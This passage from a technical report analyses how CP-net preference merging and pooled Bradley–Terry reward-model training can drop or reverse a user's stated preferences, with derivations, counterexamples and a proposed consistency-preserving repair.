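No position in the user's row works for a₄. The reference row puts a₄ below a₃ but above a₁ and a₂, while anything below a₃ in the user's row is also below a₁ and a₂. The algorithm therefore leaves a₄ out, which loses all four of the reference row's comparisons involving it.

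Each of those comparisons is compatible with the user's row on its own, and a conflict arises only when a₃ > a₄ is combined with a₄ > a₁ or a₄ > a₂. Linear merging, which adds one comparison at a time, would always keep a₅ > a₄. It would give the row a₅, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ if a₃ > a₄ came before the other two, and a₅, a₄, a₁, a₂, a₃ otherwise.

In Example 4, the condition is again b₁, but the reference row does not mention a₁:

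- User: a₁ > a₂ > a₃
- Reference: a₅ > a₂ > a₃

The new value, a₅, has to go above a₂ and a₃. In the user's row, a₁ already has that position, so the algorithm puts a₅ there too and records a tie, a₁ ~ a₅. Neither the user nor the source of the reference row has compared these two values, so the algorithm is treating a missing comparison as a judgement that they are equally good.

This happens because Henckens and colleagues require that, for any two values in a ranking, either one is better or they tie. A row stored as a strict partial order could include both a₁ > a₂ > a₃ and a₅ > a₂ without ranking a₁ against a₅.

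The false tie can also prevent the algorithm from using better evidence. Suppose a second reference network ranks a₅ above a₁ under the same condition. The user's row now contains both values, so a partial merge has nothing to insert and the tie remains. If the developer had merged the second network first, the algorithm would have put a₅ above a₁. The result therefore depends on the order in which the developer merges the reference networks, even though they do not contradict each other.

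### What the correctness proof covers

Henckens and colleagues claim that the merged network keeps every strict preference in the user's network and includes every preference in the reference network that does not conflict with the user's. Their proof considers complete and partial merges separately. A complete merge copies a row only where the user has no corresponding preferences, so it cannot overwrite any. A partial merge inserts only values that the user's row lacks, so it cannot reorder the values already there, and it rejects any value that has no suitable position.

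This shows that the user's rows keep their comparisons, so the merged network also satisfies inclusion for whole outcomes. If the user's tables imply that one outcome is better than another, a chain of improving flips leads from the worse outcome to the better one, and the merged tables still allow every flip in that chain.

Preserving a preference also requires that no chain of flips implies the reverse preference. The copied rows allow new flips, which can combine with the user's own flips to form such a chain. The proof does not rule this out, because it compares each reference row only with the corresponding row in the user's table. Henckens and colleagues themselves show a merge that produces a cyclic CP-net.

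Even the claim about rows holds only if the user has one row for each condition. Suppose the software stores a₁ > a₂ and a₁ > a₃ as separate rows under b₁, and the reference row is a₂ > a₃. To merge the reference row into the user's second row, the algorithm inserts a₂ above a₃. The reference row does not include a₁, so by the reasoning of Example 4 the algorithm ties a₂ with a₁, which contradicts the user's first row.

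The claim also does not cover the user's ties, and Henckens and colleagues acknowledge that merging can remove one. For example, if the user ties a₁ with a₂ and the reference row is a₁ > a₃ > a₂, inserting a₃ between them would break the tie and overrule the user's judgement.

The claim that the merged network includes every compatible reference preference is false. Example 3 is a counterexample, because a₅ > a₄ conflicts with nothing in the user's network but is missing from the result. A simpler counterexample is a row where the user ranks a₁ above both a₂ and a₃ but does not compare a₂ with a₃. If the reference row ranks a₂ above a₃, adding that comparison would give the consistent ranking a₁, a₂, a₃. But the partial merge only handles values missing from the user's row, and both a₂ and a₃ are already there, so it adds nothing.

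The algorithm can fill in missing rows and missing values, but not a missing comparison between two values in the same row. A developer could fix this by applying one of the methods from the previous section to each row, treating its values as the options. Haret and Wallner's procedure, linear merging and the prioritized consistent union would all add a₂ > a₃ here and leave a₁ and a₅ unranked in Example 4. With any of these methods, the developer would still have to check the flips between whole outcomes to prevent cycles that involve several tables.

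### Why unfolding takes exponential time

Henckens and colleagues calculate that the running time grows no faster than n⁵, where n is the number of features. They assume that a network with n features and n unconditional preferences unfolds into n × n × n rows. Unfolding and folding would then each take on the order of n³ steps, and merging would take n × n² × n² = n⁵ steps.

But their definition of unfolding creates a row for every combination of the other features' values. If all n features have two values, one unconditional preference unfolds into 2ⁿ⁻¹ rows. With one such preference for each feature, the totals are:

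| Features | Rows from one preference | Rows in total | n³ | n⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 5,120 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 10,485,760 | 8,000 | 3,200,000 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 16,106,127,360 | 27,000 | 24,300,000 |

With 20 features, writing out the rows alone takes more than n⁵ steps. Each added feature doubles the total and adds a little more for its own preference. Unfolding therefore takes exponential time, and no fixed power of n bounds it.

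Most of these rows are unnecessary. Two tables for the same feature need to be unfolded only over the features that are its parents in at least one of the networks. If the user's choice of wine depends on the soup and the reference choice depends on the dessert, four rows are enough, no matter how many other features there are. The merged table then has at most as many rows as the product of the two complete tables' row counts. Ali and colleagues use the same kind of combined table to find the best consensus among a fixed number of networks.

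### Completing a network from similar users' data

Henckens and colleagues do not specify how to choose the reference network, though they suggest that voting could produce one that represents a whole group. *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) describes another way to summarise a group. A probabilistic CP-net assigns a probability to each possible ranking in a table row, which lets a system use past customers' CP-nets to make predictions about a new user whose preferences are unknown.

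The summary is approximate because it treats the rows as independent. Suppose half of the customers prefer fish soup and white wine, and the other half prefer vegetable soup and red wine, each regardless of the other choice. The summary gives each preference a probability of one half, so it gives the combination of fish soup and red wine a probability of one quarter, although no customer prefers that combination. If a user states a preference for fish soup, the summary still gives white wine a probability of one half, even though every customer who prefers fish soup also prefers white wine.

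In *Web Service Selection with Incomplete or Inconsistent User Preferences*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2009) use such connections. They first find past users whose preferences resemble the current user's. To measure the similarity of two users, they count comparisons between outcomes that differ in one feature, and divide the number that both users' networks share by the number that appear in only one. They can calculate this from the tables without listing the outcomes. With three two-valued features, for example, an unconditional row accounts for four comparisons and a row with one parent for two.

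The similar users then vote on the rows that the current user's network lacks. The method adds these rows in descending order of votes until the search returns a manageable number of services, skipping any row that would create a cycle among whole outcomes. So if the user's own rows contain no cycle, the lemma on preservation applies, and the merged network reverses none of the user's preferences. Asymmetric merging lacks this check. The check can be slow, because Haret and colleagues report that checking a generalised CP-net for cycles is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time.

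If the user's own rows contain a cycle, Wang and colleagues score each row by multiplying its votes by the number of single-feature comparisons it implies, then delete the row with the lowest score. In their example, four conflicting rows score 6, 3, 4 and 5, so they delete the second, even though the third has fewer votes. The method therefore discards one of the user's statements based on other people's votes, when the user could have been asked instead.

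Wang and colleagues tested the method with 10,000 randomly generated services and 5,000 simulated past users. The users were in ten groups, each made up of altered and incomplete copies of one network, which made similar users easy to find. In one test, adding three preferences reduced the number of recommended services from 800 to 20. However, incorrect preferences would also shorten the list, and the test did not measure whether the added preferences matched the user's.

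Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Collaborative Approaches to Complementing Qualitative Preferences of Agents for Effective Service Selection*, did compare recommendations with the simulated users' full preferences. They tried three ways to find similar users: grouping people into clusters, selecting everyone above a similarity threshold, and comparing the services that people had chosen before. Each similar user's vote counts in proportion to their similarity. The score for adding a row is

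score = λ × support + (1 − λ) × selectivity,

where support is the weighted vote, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, selectivity is the share of service types that the row would help to tell apart, and λ is usually 0.5. A row can therefore score well because it separates many options, even if few similar users support it. For a two-valued feature, both possible rankings directly compare the same pairs, so selectivity mainly affects which gap the method fills first.

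The paper describes no check for cycles, but it assumes that everyone's network has the same dependency graph. If that graph has no cycle and each condition has one consistent row, Boutilier and colleagues' result guarantees a consistent ranking of the outcomes once the tables are complete, so the user's preferences are safe. Otherwise, the method needs the same check as the 2009 version.

The experiments simulated 1,000 users and treated 32,561 records from a census dataset as imaginary dating services. Accuracy was the share of recommended services that suited the user's full preferences.

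| Method of finding similar users | Result |
|---|---|
| Clusters | Much higher accuracy than the 1.5% without completion, for users whose networks were 20% complete |
| Similarity threshold | About 87.5% accuracy with thresholds from 0.65 to 0.8, and erratic results above 0.8 because few users qualified |
| Past choices | About as accurate as the threshold method with three recorded choices, and more accurate with four |

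Accuracy also rose when the past users' networks were more complete. These results show that completion can work when similar people share the preferences a user has left out. The experiments did not test how often real people share these preferences, because Wang and colleagues generated all the preferences and took only the service records from real data.

A developer can also try to complete a network without any raters. *Completion of User Preference based on CP-nets in Automated Negotiation* (Cai, Zhan and Jiang) infers the tables from comparisons the user has already made between outcomes, and reports that this helps software negotiate better agreements for its users. When no network of the required form fits all of the comparisons, the algorithm looks for one that fits as many as possible, so it does not guarantee inclusion.

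Their negotiating software also needs a number for every outcome, including outcomes that the inferred tables do not rank against each other. Cai and colleagues start from the worst outcomes and work upwards, giving each outcome the highest value among those directly below it plus a random amount between 0 and 1. An outcome that the tables rank higher always receives a higher number. If the tables do not rank a pair, the order depends partly on the random amounts and can change from run to run.

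## Why conditional preferences can be reversed after merging

A merged CP-net can reverse a user's preferences even if it contains every row the user supplied and no copied row conflicts with any of them. The following example, derived here rather than taken from the literature, needs only two features: the length of an assistant's answer (short or long) and its format (prose or list). The user prefers short answers in prose and long answers in lists, but has not said whether prose or lists are better. The raters prefer lists for short answers and prose for long ones.

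| Source | Condition | Preference | Comparison between whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | prose | short > long | short prose > long prose |
| Raters | long | prose > list | long prose > long list |
| User | list | long > short | long list > short list |
| Raters | short | list > prose | short list > short prose |

Asymmetric merging copies both of the raters' rows, because the user's table for format is empty. Unfolding changes nothing, since each condition already covers the only other feature. The merged network therefore contains all four rows, and their comparisons form a cycle:

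short prose > long prose > long list > short list > short prose

Merging keeps the user's rows but not the ranking they implied. The closure puts long prose above short prose, because long prose beats long lists, which beat short lists, which beat short prose. It also puts short lists above long lists. An assistant that searched for the best answer by making improving flips would cycle through all four answers forever.

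This is the four-item cycle from earlier, with short prose as a, long prose as b, long lists as c and short lists as d. It is harder to spot in a CP-net because the links come from two different tables, each of which is consistent on its own. If answers have three more two-valued features that nobody has mentioned, the all-else-equal reading produces a separate cycle for each of their eight combinations, so all 32 possible answers lie on a cycle.

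In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) use four rows with the same structure to distinguish two kinds of consistency. A network is *locally consistent* if no table ranks a value above itself, whatever values the other features have, and consistent if no whole outcome ranks above itself. The length-and-format network is locally consistent but not consistent.

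Pooling the raters can produce the same cycle before the user's preferences are added. Rauer and colleagues describe four people who each accept three of these four rows and reject the fourth. Each person's network is consistent, but three of the four people accept each row, so the consensus network with the fewest disagreements contains all four rows and therefore the cycle. A developer who builds a reference network this way needs to check it for cycles before merging.

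### Loops of dependencies

The user's preference about length depends on format, and the raters' preference about format depends on length. Neither network's dependency graph has a cycle, but the merged graph does, because it has arrows in both directions between length and format. A cycle in the dependency graph is called a *loop* below, to distinguish the two kinds of cycle.

The earlier example of a merge that yields a cyclic CP-net comes from Henckens and colleagues, who return to such networks in their closing remarks. But their proof checks each row separately, so it cannot be used to detect the problem here, which no single row causes.

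A loop can also be harmless, as it was when the soup and the wine had to match. Suppose the raters had the opposite tastes and preferred prose for short answers and lists for long ones. The arrows would be the same, but short prose and long lists would each beat both long prose and short lists, so there would be no cycle. The raters would then agree with the user, who likes short answers with prose and long answers with lists. Raters who like the opposite pairings create a cycle because they keep undoing the user's improvements.

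Goldsmith and colleagues consider a diner who wants red wine to go with meat and white wine with fish, and point out that every network expressing this diner's preferences over dinners contains a loop. A rule that forbids all loops would therefore exclude some ordinary tastes.

### Clashes without a loop

Incomplete tables can produce a cycle even without a loop. In the earlier example by Haret and colleagues, one person's preferences over a single feature clash when three conditions all hold. If one of the clashing statements comes from the user and the others from raters, merging reverses the user's preference.

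Suppose the assistant's answer can also be a diagram, may or may not have references, and can be plain or chatty in tone. The user now says only that prose is better than a list when the answer is short. The raters prefer lists to diagrams when the answer has references, and diagrams to prose when the tone is chatty. All the arrows point to format, so they form no loop, and no two statements compare the same pair of formats. But for a short, chatty answer with references, the three statements together rank prose above lists, lists above diagrams, and diagrams above prose.

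Unfolding detects this clash because it gives format a separate row for each combination of length, references and tone. The rows for short answers are:

| References and tone | User | Raters | Merged row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references, plain | prose > list | nothing | prose > list |
| References, plain | prose > list | list > diagram | prose > list > diagram |
| No references, chatty | prose > list | diagram > prose | diagram > prose > list |
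| References, chatty | prose > list | list > diagram > prose | prose > list |

In the bottom row, a diagram would have to go below a list and above prose. The user's row has no such position, so asymmetric merging leaves diagrams out. The raters' statements still apply to the other combinations, where they cause no problem.

Unfolding also matters when the user's statement has no condition. In another example by Haret and colleagues, Alice is looking for a home in New York and prefers Queens to Brooklyn and Brooklyn to Manhattan. She later adds that, among expensive homes, she prefers Manhattan to Queens, which creates a cycle among the three boroughs for those homes. If this addition had come from raters instead, software that compared conditions without unfolding them would find no row of Alice's for expensive homes and would copy the raters' row. Unfolding first gives Alice a row for expensive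 homes that already ranks Queens above Manhattan, so the software would not insert the raters' row.

The software might never detect such a cycle by itself. Alice also prefers a shared flat when the price is normal and the home is not in Manhattan. A normally priced shared flat in Queens is therefore unbeaten, and a search that reaches it will stop there. Haret and colleagues report that it is easy to check whether a given outcome is unbeaten, but an unbeaten outcome does not rule out a cycle elsewhere.

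Unfolding takes more computation when more features affect the same table. If raters supply 20 statements about format, each with a different two-valued feature as its condition, the unfolded table has 2²⁰ rows, or just over a million. The earlier shortcut of unfolding only over a feature's parents does not make this table smaller, because all 20 features are parents of format.

A developer can often find the clashes without writing out these rows. The following method is a derivation. A shortest cycle among k values has at most k links, and each link comes from one row, so it is enough to check sets of up to k rows whose conditions can all hold together. If each condition lists the required values of some features, the conditions can hold together unless two of them require different values of the same feature. With three formats and 100 rows that each compare two of them, there are 4,950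 pairs and 161,700 sets of three to check. The method becomes slow when a feature has many values.

### What checking costs in general

Haret and colleagues prove that checking consistency is coNP-complete for networks with incomplete tables and no loops. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and a coNP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Here, the proof of a "no" answer is a combination of feature values under which the rows clash. A computer can quickly check a given combination, but nobody knows a method that always finds a clashing one quickly.

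The proof uses a network with a single statement, which ranks some value above itself under a condition that can be any logical formula. The network is inconsistent exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true, so a fast test for consistency would also be a fast test for whether a logical formula can be true.

Simpler conditions make the problem easier only if the features have few values. Rauer, Basu and Honavar note in *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time* that local consistency is quick to check for two-valued features, because comparing the statements two at a time is enough. They credit Nic Wilson with the proof that the check is coNP-complete in general.

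Goldsmith and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if loops are allowed. Limited memory is enough because a search for a cycle can pick a starting outcome, guess one improving flip after another, and stop on returning to the start, storing only the starting outcome and the latest ones. With 30 two-valued features, each outcome takes 30 bits, even though there are about a billion outcomes the cycle could pass through. A computer can replace the guesses with a systematic search that still needs only a moderate amount of memory.

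Goldsmith and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in the class by translating planning problems into preference networks. In a planning problem, a program looks for actions that lead from one state to another. In the translation, states become outcomes, actions become table rows, and a plan becomes a chain of improving flips. The result holds even for networks with complete, locally consistent tables, so unfolding every table does not make loops easier to deal with.

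A developer could check preservation directly by testing, for each preference in the user's network, whether the merged network also implies the reverse. This is no easier in general, because deciding whether one outcome beats another is also PSPACE-complete.

### A condition that guarantees preservation

A developer can avoid the general problem by accepting only networks that meet a stricter condition. Suppose that the merged network contains every row the user supplied, and that:

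1. its dependency graph has no loop; and
2. no fully unfolded row contains a cycle of values.

Then the merged network preserves every preference that the user's rows imply.

This condition is known to guarantee consistency. Rauer, Basu and Honavar call it *fully acyclic* and credit it to Wilson's *Extending CP-Nets with Stronger Conditional Preference Statements* (2004). The proof below, including the step from consistency to preservation, was derived for this report.

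Suppose the merged network had a cycle of improving flips. At least one feature changes value on the cycle. Because the dependency graph has no loop, one can list each feature after its parents. Let X be the first feature on this list that changes. All of X's parents come earlier, so they keep the same values throughout the cycle, and the same unfolded row for X applies at every step.

Each time the value of X changes in the cycle, it moves to one that this row ranks higher, yet it ends where it started. The row therefore contains a cycle of values, which contradicts condition 2, so the merged network has no cycle of outcomes. The merged network also allows every flip that the user's network allows, so it includes all of the user's comparisons, and the lemma on preservation implies that it reverses none of them.

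Both conditions are needed. The length-and-format network satisfies condition 2 but has a loop. Both features change during its cycle, and each is the other's parent, so neither can serve as X. The statements about prose, lists and diagrams satisfy condition 1 but fail condition 2 without the merge's row-by-row check. There, X is format, which cycles through its values while everything else stays the same.

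Condition 2 is also necessary for consistency, because any clash within a row produces a cycle of outcomes. As Goldsmith and colleagues explain for two-valued features, a row's condition never mentions the feature the row ranks. The condition therefore still holds after that feature is flipped, so the next flip in the clash is allowed. Condition 1 is not necessary, as the diner's harmless loop shows.

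### A repair and what it discards

The condition suggests a way to merge networks without reversing the user's preferences, which is again a derivation:

1. Start with the user's rows and the arrows they imply.
2. Take the raters' rows one at a time, starting with those that the most raters support. Skip any row whose arrows would close a loop.
3. Unfold each remaining row over the feature's parents. Within each unfolded row, add only comparisons that do not create a cycle of values.

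If the user's own network meets both conditions, the result does too, so it preserves the user's preferences. Testing for loops is fast because it only involves following arrows between features, not flips between outcomes. The third step can still be slow if a feature has many parents.

In the length-and-format example, the user's rows give an arrow from format to length. Each of the raters' two rows would add an arrow from length to format and create a cycle, so the repair skips both. The merged order contains only the user's preferences for short prose over long prose and long lists over short lists, and leaves the other four pairs unranked.

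The repair would accept a row without a condition, such as "prose is better than a list". Adding that row to the user's gives a complete ranking: short prose, long prose, long list, short list. But a developer should not remove the conditions from the raters' rows just to get them accepted. The raters prefer prose for long answers but lists for short ones, and this ranking puts short prose above short lists.

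The repair discards more than necessary. Either of the raters' rows could be added to the user's without causing a cycle, although the resulting ranking would reverse the preference in the other row. If the raters preferred prose for short answers and lists for long ones, both rows could be added safely, but the repair would still discard them because it depends only on the arrows.

### Keeping more of the raters' rows

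Rauer, Basu and Honavar offer a weaker condition that is still quick to check for two-valued features. They ignore an arrow if the rows that produce it all mention the same value of the parent. The network is consistent if it is locally consistent and the remaining arrows form no loop.

This is because rows of this kind can be treated as if they applied whatever value the parent had. Suppose the merged network contains only one row about format, a preference for prose in long answers. Dropping the condition "long" can only add comparisons, and it removes the arrow from length to format. If the larger set has no cycle, neither does the original. The developer drops the condition only for the test, and the merged network keeps the row as the raters stated it. In the example, the test accepts whichever of the raters' rows comes first. It rejects the second because the two rows together mention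 both short and long, so the test must include the arrow from length to format again.

A more accurate test examines the features in each loop. Two features belong to the same group if following the arrows leads from each one to the other. For every setting of the parents outside a group, the test checks whether flips of the features inside it can form a cycle. The proof above still works with groups in place of features, because the first group that changes has fixed outside parents, so the cycle of outcomes would produce a cycle within that group. Length and format form a group with four combinations, which software can check almost instantly, but a group of 20 two-valued features has more than a million combinations for each setting of its outside parents.

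The number of raters' rows that each test lets in, out of two, depends on what the raters prefer:

| Test | Raters prefer short lists and long prose | Raters prefer short prose and long lists |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | 0 | 0 |
| No loops after ignoring arrows based on one value | 1 | 1 |
| No cycles within any group | 1 | 2 |

The group test is also useful when the loop comes from the user. Suppose the user, when asked about short answers, says that prose is better than a list. This preference adds an arrow from length to format, which creates a loop in the user's own network, so the simple repair no longer guarantees anything. The group test finds no cycle in the user's three preferences, and it also accepts the raters' preference for prose in long answers. The resulting ranking is short prose, long prose, long list, short list. The test discards only the raters' preference for lists in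 short answers, which the user has now contradicted.

Rauer and Basu (2026), in *On Sufficient Conditions for Consistency Checking in CP-theory Preferences*, use groups of features in a related way. They start from search trees that rank outcomes by one feature at a time, in an order that can differ between branches. If a tree's ranking agrees with every statement, the statements are consistent. No such tree exists for preferences like the diner's, because the best wine depends on the food and vice versa, so neither can come first.

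Rauer and Basu therefore let one step of the tree rank combinations of several features. A tree that ranks combinations of wine and food in one step can represent the diner's preferences. They prove that deciding whether a suitable tree exists is coNP-complete for any fixed limit on the number of features in a step. If a step can include all the features, a suitable tree exists exactly when the statements are consistent.

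Instead of testing rows as they come in, a developer could merge everything and then remove the fewest statements needed to break all the cycles. Rauer and colleagues studied this problem. Their method finds some cycles, uses integer programming to choose the smallest set of statements that breaks them, and repeats until no cycles remain. In the length-and-format example, removing any one of the four rows is enough, so two of the four smallest solutions discard something the user said.

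The integer program has a variable for each statement, which equals 1 if the program removes the statement and 0 if it keeps it. Fixing the variables for the user's statements at 0 ensures that the program keeps those statements. A solution still exists as long as the user's own statements have no cycle, because the program could remove all of the raters' statements. In the example, the program would remove one of the raters' two rows, and the developer could decide which one by the number of raters behind each.

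Rauer and colleagues tested the unprotected method on sets of three randomly generated networks, each consistent on its own. With nine two-valued features, the combined networks had about 470 statements, and the method had to remove just over a third of them to break the cycles. Many of these cycles came from statements that directly contradicted each other, which a merge that gives the user priority would partly resolve beforehand. The running time rose from 9–15 seconds with eight features to 66–87 seconds with nine, because the method works on a graph of all outcomes, which doubles in size with each added feature. Rauer and colleagues note that running the method on the dependency graph would be faster but would usually remove more statements than necessary.

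## How pooled training treats a single user's comparisons

The repairs described so far protect the user by leaving out some of the raters' comparisons. Pooled training of a reward model instead puts everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fits a single score function to all of them. The user's comparisons enter the same training loss as everyone else's, so their effect depends on the number and content of the other comparisons.

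If the user's and the raters' comparisons together contain no cycle, and the model can give each response any score, some set of scores agrees with every comparison. Training that drives the loss towards zero then preserves all of the user's comparisons. If the combined comparisons conflict, training may not preserve all of the user's.

### Direct disagreement

Suppose that one user prefers a to b and nine raters prefer b to a. Let d be the score of a minus the score of b. The total loss is

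−log σ(d) − 9 log σ(−d).

The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 1/10, so d = −ln 9, or about −2.2. The fitted odds that a beats b are one to nine, the same as the split among the ten people. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that the fit matches the split exactly whenever people disagree about a and b and nobody has compared a with anything else.

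The user's one comparison does affect the scores. If all ten people preferred b, a wider lead for b would always reduce the loss, so no finite scores would minimise it. The user's comparison limits b's lead to 2.2 points. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that an extra comparison in favour of a never lowers a's score relative to any other option. The user's comparison therefore moves the scores in the right direction, but it may not be enough to put a first.

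### Indirect disagreement

The user can also lose when nobody else has compared a with b. Suppose that the user's a > b has weight w, meaning that training multiplies its loss by w, while n raters say b > c and n say c > a. This is the three-item cycle from earlier, and the following solution is a derivation. The loss is

L = −w log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − n log σ(r(b) − r(c)) − n log σ(r(c) − r(a)).

Each comparison pushes two scores apart with a force equal to its weight times the probability the model gives to the opposite answer. At the best fit, the forces on each option cancel. The n comparisons b > c push c's score down and the n comparisons c > a push it up, so the fit puts c's score midway between those of a and b.

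Let x be the score of a minus the score of b. The forces on a cancel when

w σ(−x) = n σ(x/2).

The left side falls as x grows and the right side rises, so they are equal at exactly one value of x. When x is 0, the left side is w/2 and the right side is n/2, so the solution is positive, and the user's preference survives, only if w is greater than n.

With w = 1 and n = 2, x is about −1.06, and the model gives a over b a probability of about 0.26. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of raters, compared with raters who contradict the user directly:

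| n | n raters say b > a | n raters say b > c and n say c > a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 26% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |

Indirect opposition reduces the influence of the user's comparison more than direct opposition does, only partly because it involves twice as many comparisons. If twenty raters contradicted the user directly, a would have a probability of 4.8%, four times the 1.2% it gets with ten raters on each link. The rest of the difference arises because leads add up along the chain. With ten raters on each link, b leads c by 2.2 points and c leads a by 2.2, so b leads a by 4.4. If different people supplied the two links, none of them has expressed a view that implies b > a.

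A longer chain does not lower the weight the user needs. If n raters support each link of b > c > d > a, the threshold is still w > n, because each link contributes a gradient of size n/2 when all the scores are equal. Disagreement among the raters does lower the threshold. If 100 raters compare b with c and another 100 compare c with a, and each group splits 60 to 40 in favour of the chain, the user's weight needs to exceed only the margin of 20.

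### Priority as a weight and priority as a rule

A developer can give the user priority by raising the weight w, but enough other raters can still outweigh the user at any fixed w, as with weighted comparisons. Under a rule such as prioritized merging, whether the user's comparison holds does not depend on the number of other raters.

The developer could instead choose the weight after counting the raters, but a large weight also disturbs pairs that the user has not mentioned. Suppose that 80 raters say b > c and 60 say c > a, with nobody opposed to either. Solving the same equations with unequal numbers gives these orders:

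| Weight of the user's a > b | Order of the scores |
|---|---|
| Below 48 | b, c, a |
| 48 to 69 | b, a, c |
| 69 to 120 | a, b, c |
| Above 120 | a, c, b |

The user's preference survives once the weight passes about 69, the harmonic mean of 80 and 60. Above 120, the fit also reverses b > c, which 80 raters support and the user has not contradicted, because it spreads the conflict over both links of the chain. When the links have equal support, any weight large enough to preserve a > b reverses both of the raters' preferences. Dropping one is enough to resolve the conflict, and linear merging would keep the other.

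Weights can also compensate for some people supplying more comparisons than others. If the weights of each person's comparisons must add up to 1, and the same n raters supply both links, each of their comparisons counts for one half. The user then beats one rater, ties with two and loses to three.

Weighting comparisons by annotator requires a record of who made each one, and some datasets do not include one. A developer cannot recover this information from the choices alone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons from a mixed group cannot identify the types of annotator in it, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

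### Pooling as a Borda count

A pool of comparisons from many people omits who gave each answer, even though this affected the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such an omitted influence *hidden context*. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats another option. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores and a model that can give each option any score.

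The Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so red comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. A user among those three would have that stated preference overruled because of how everyone ranks green.

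The user would also have a reason to exaggerate. If two of the three who like blue best falsely put red last, red's total falls to five and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport, a familiar weakness of the Borda count. Under a rule that preserves whatever the user states, the user no longer has this reason to lie about red and green, because stating blue > red is enough to rank blue above red.

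Pooling also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot used mostly by students from high-income families. Most of the students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80% of the students are high-income, and information about the grant makes an answer one unit less useful to each of them but ten units more useful to each low-income student. Including the information makes answers 1.2 units more useful on average, but only 20% of the comparisons favour it.

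The theorem does not apply to the indirect case, where the pairs have different numbers of comparisons. If the developer reweighted the data so that each pair counted equally, the user's comparison would weigh as much as all n comparisons on each of the other pairs. All three options would then have the same Borda count and the same score.

### Losing a preference that nobody disputes

Social choice theorists test voting methods against axioms, conditions that a reasonable method should meet. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a single ranking, the result is that ranking.

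Bradley–Terry training fails the second test even when it can give each option any score. In an example by Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats b by 3 comparisons to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities rank the options a, b, c, but the fitted scores are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c, because b's large win over c lifts it above a. When they sampled datasets uniformly from those in which the majorities rank three options consistently, the fit contradicted the majority ranking in 16.6% of them.

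They also prove that such a model satisfies a version of Pareto optimality. But a real reward model has to compute each score from features of the response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study linear rewards, where the score is a weighted sum of the features. They prove that fitting these rewards with the Bradley–Terry loss or a wide range of other convex losses can violate both axioms, even if every voter supplies a complete ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

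The proof uses two groups of voters who rank three widely spaced options in opposite orders. Each option also has a near-copy, and everyone prefers the copy c′ to c. Because c′ and c have almost the same features, their order hardly affects the loss. The weights that best fit the conflicting comparisons of the other options happen to rank c above c′.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure as a limited budget, using an example with one voter. With numbers chosen here to fit their example, let the voter value two features at 0.5 and 1, and let the options have these features:

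| Option | Features | Value to the voter | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The voter ranks c above b, but the best-fitting model ranks c below b if its two weights must form a vector of length 1. Option a is far from both other options, so comparisons with a dominate the loss, and the best fit gives nearly all the weight to the first feature. When several voters disagree, the weights stay small even without an explicit limit, because large scores increase the loss on the disputed comparisons.

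The user's comparisons between similar responses are the most easily reversed. Pooled training can reverse the user's preference between two almost identical answers even when every rater shares that preference.

Pareto optimality can fail even with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer, with as few as three voters. Their proofs position the options to produce the failure, so they don't establish how often it occurs. Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses have equal length and are spread evenly across all directions, although majority consistency can still fail.

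Other methods enforce the axioms directly. Ge and colleagues' rule fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it takes the options that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each response's score deviate from the linear formula, and minimise the total deviation needed to satisfy the axioms. The deviations exist only for responses in the data, so new responses get only the linear score. On a dataset that records each annotator's labels, a version of the method that also penalises errors in the linear part produced 16.12% fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry training. Both methods protect unanimous and majority preferences, so they do not help a user whom most raters contradict.

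A more detailed representation of the responses can expose more conflict. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from responses that the representation does not distinguish, and the other from pooled preferences that no single score can fit. For example, suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An exact fit would need a score difference of log 2 in each comparison, which is impossible because the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that the total avoidable loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

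### How much annotators disagree

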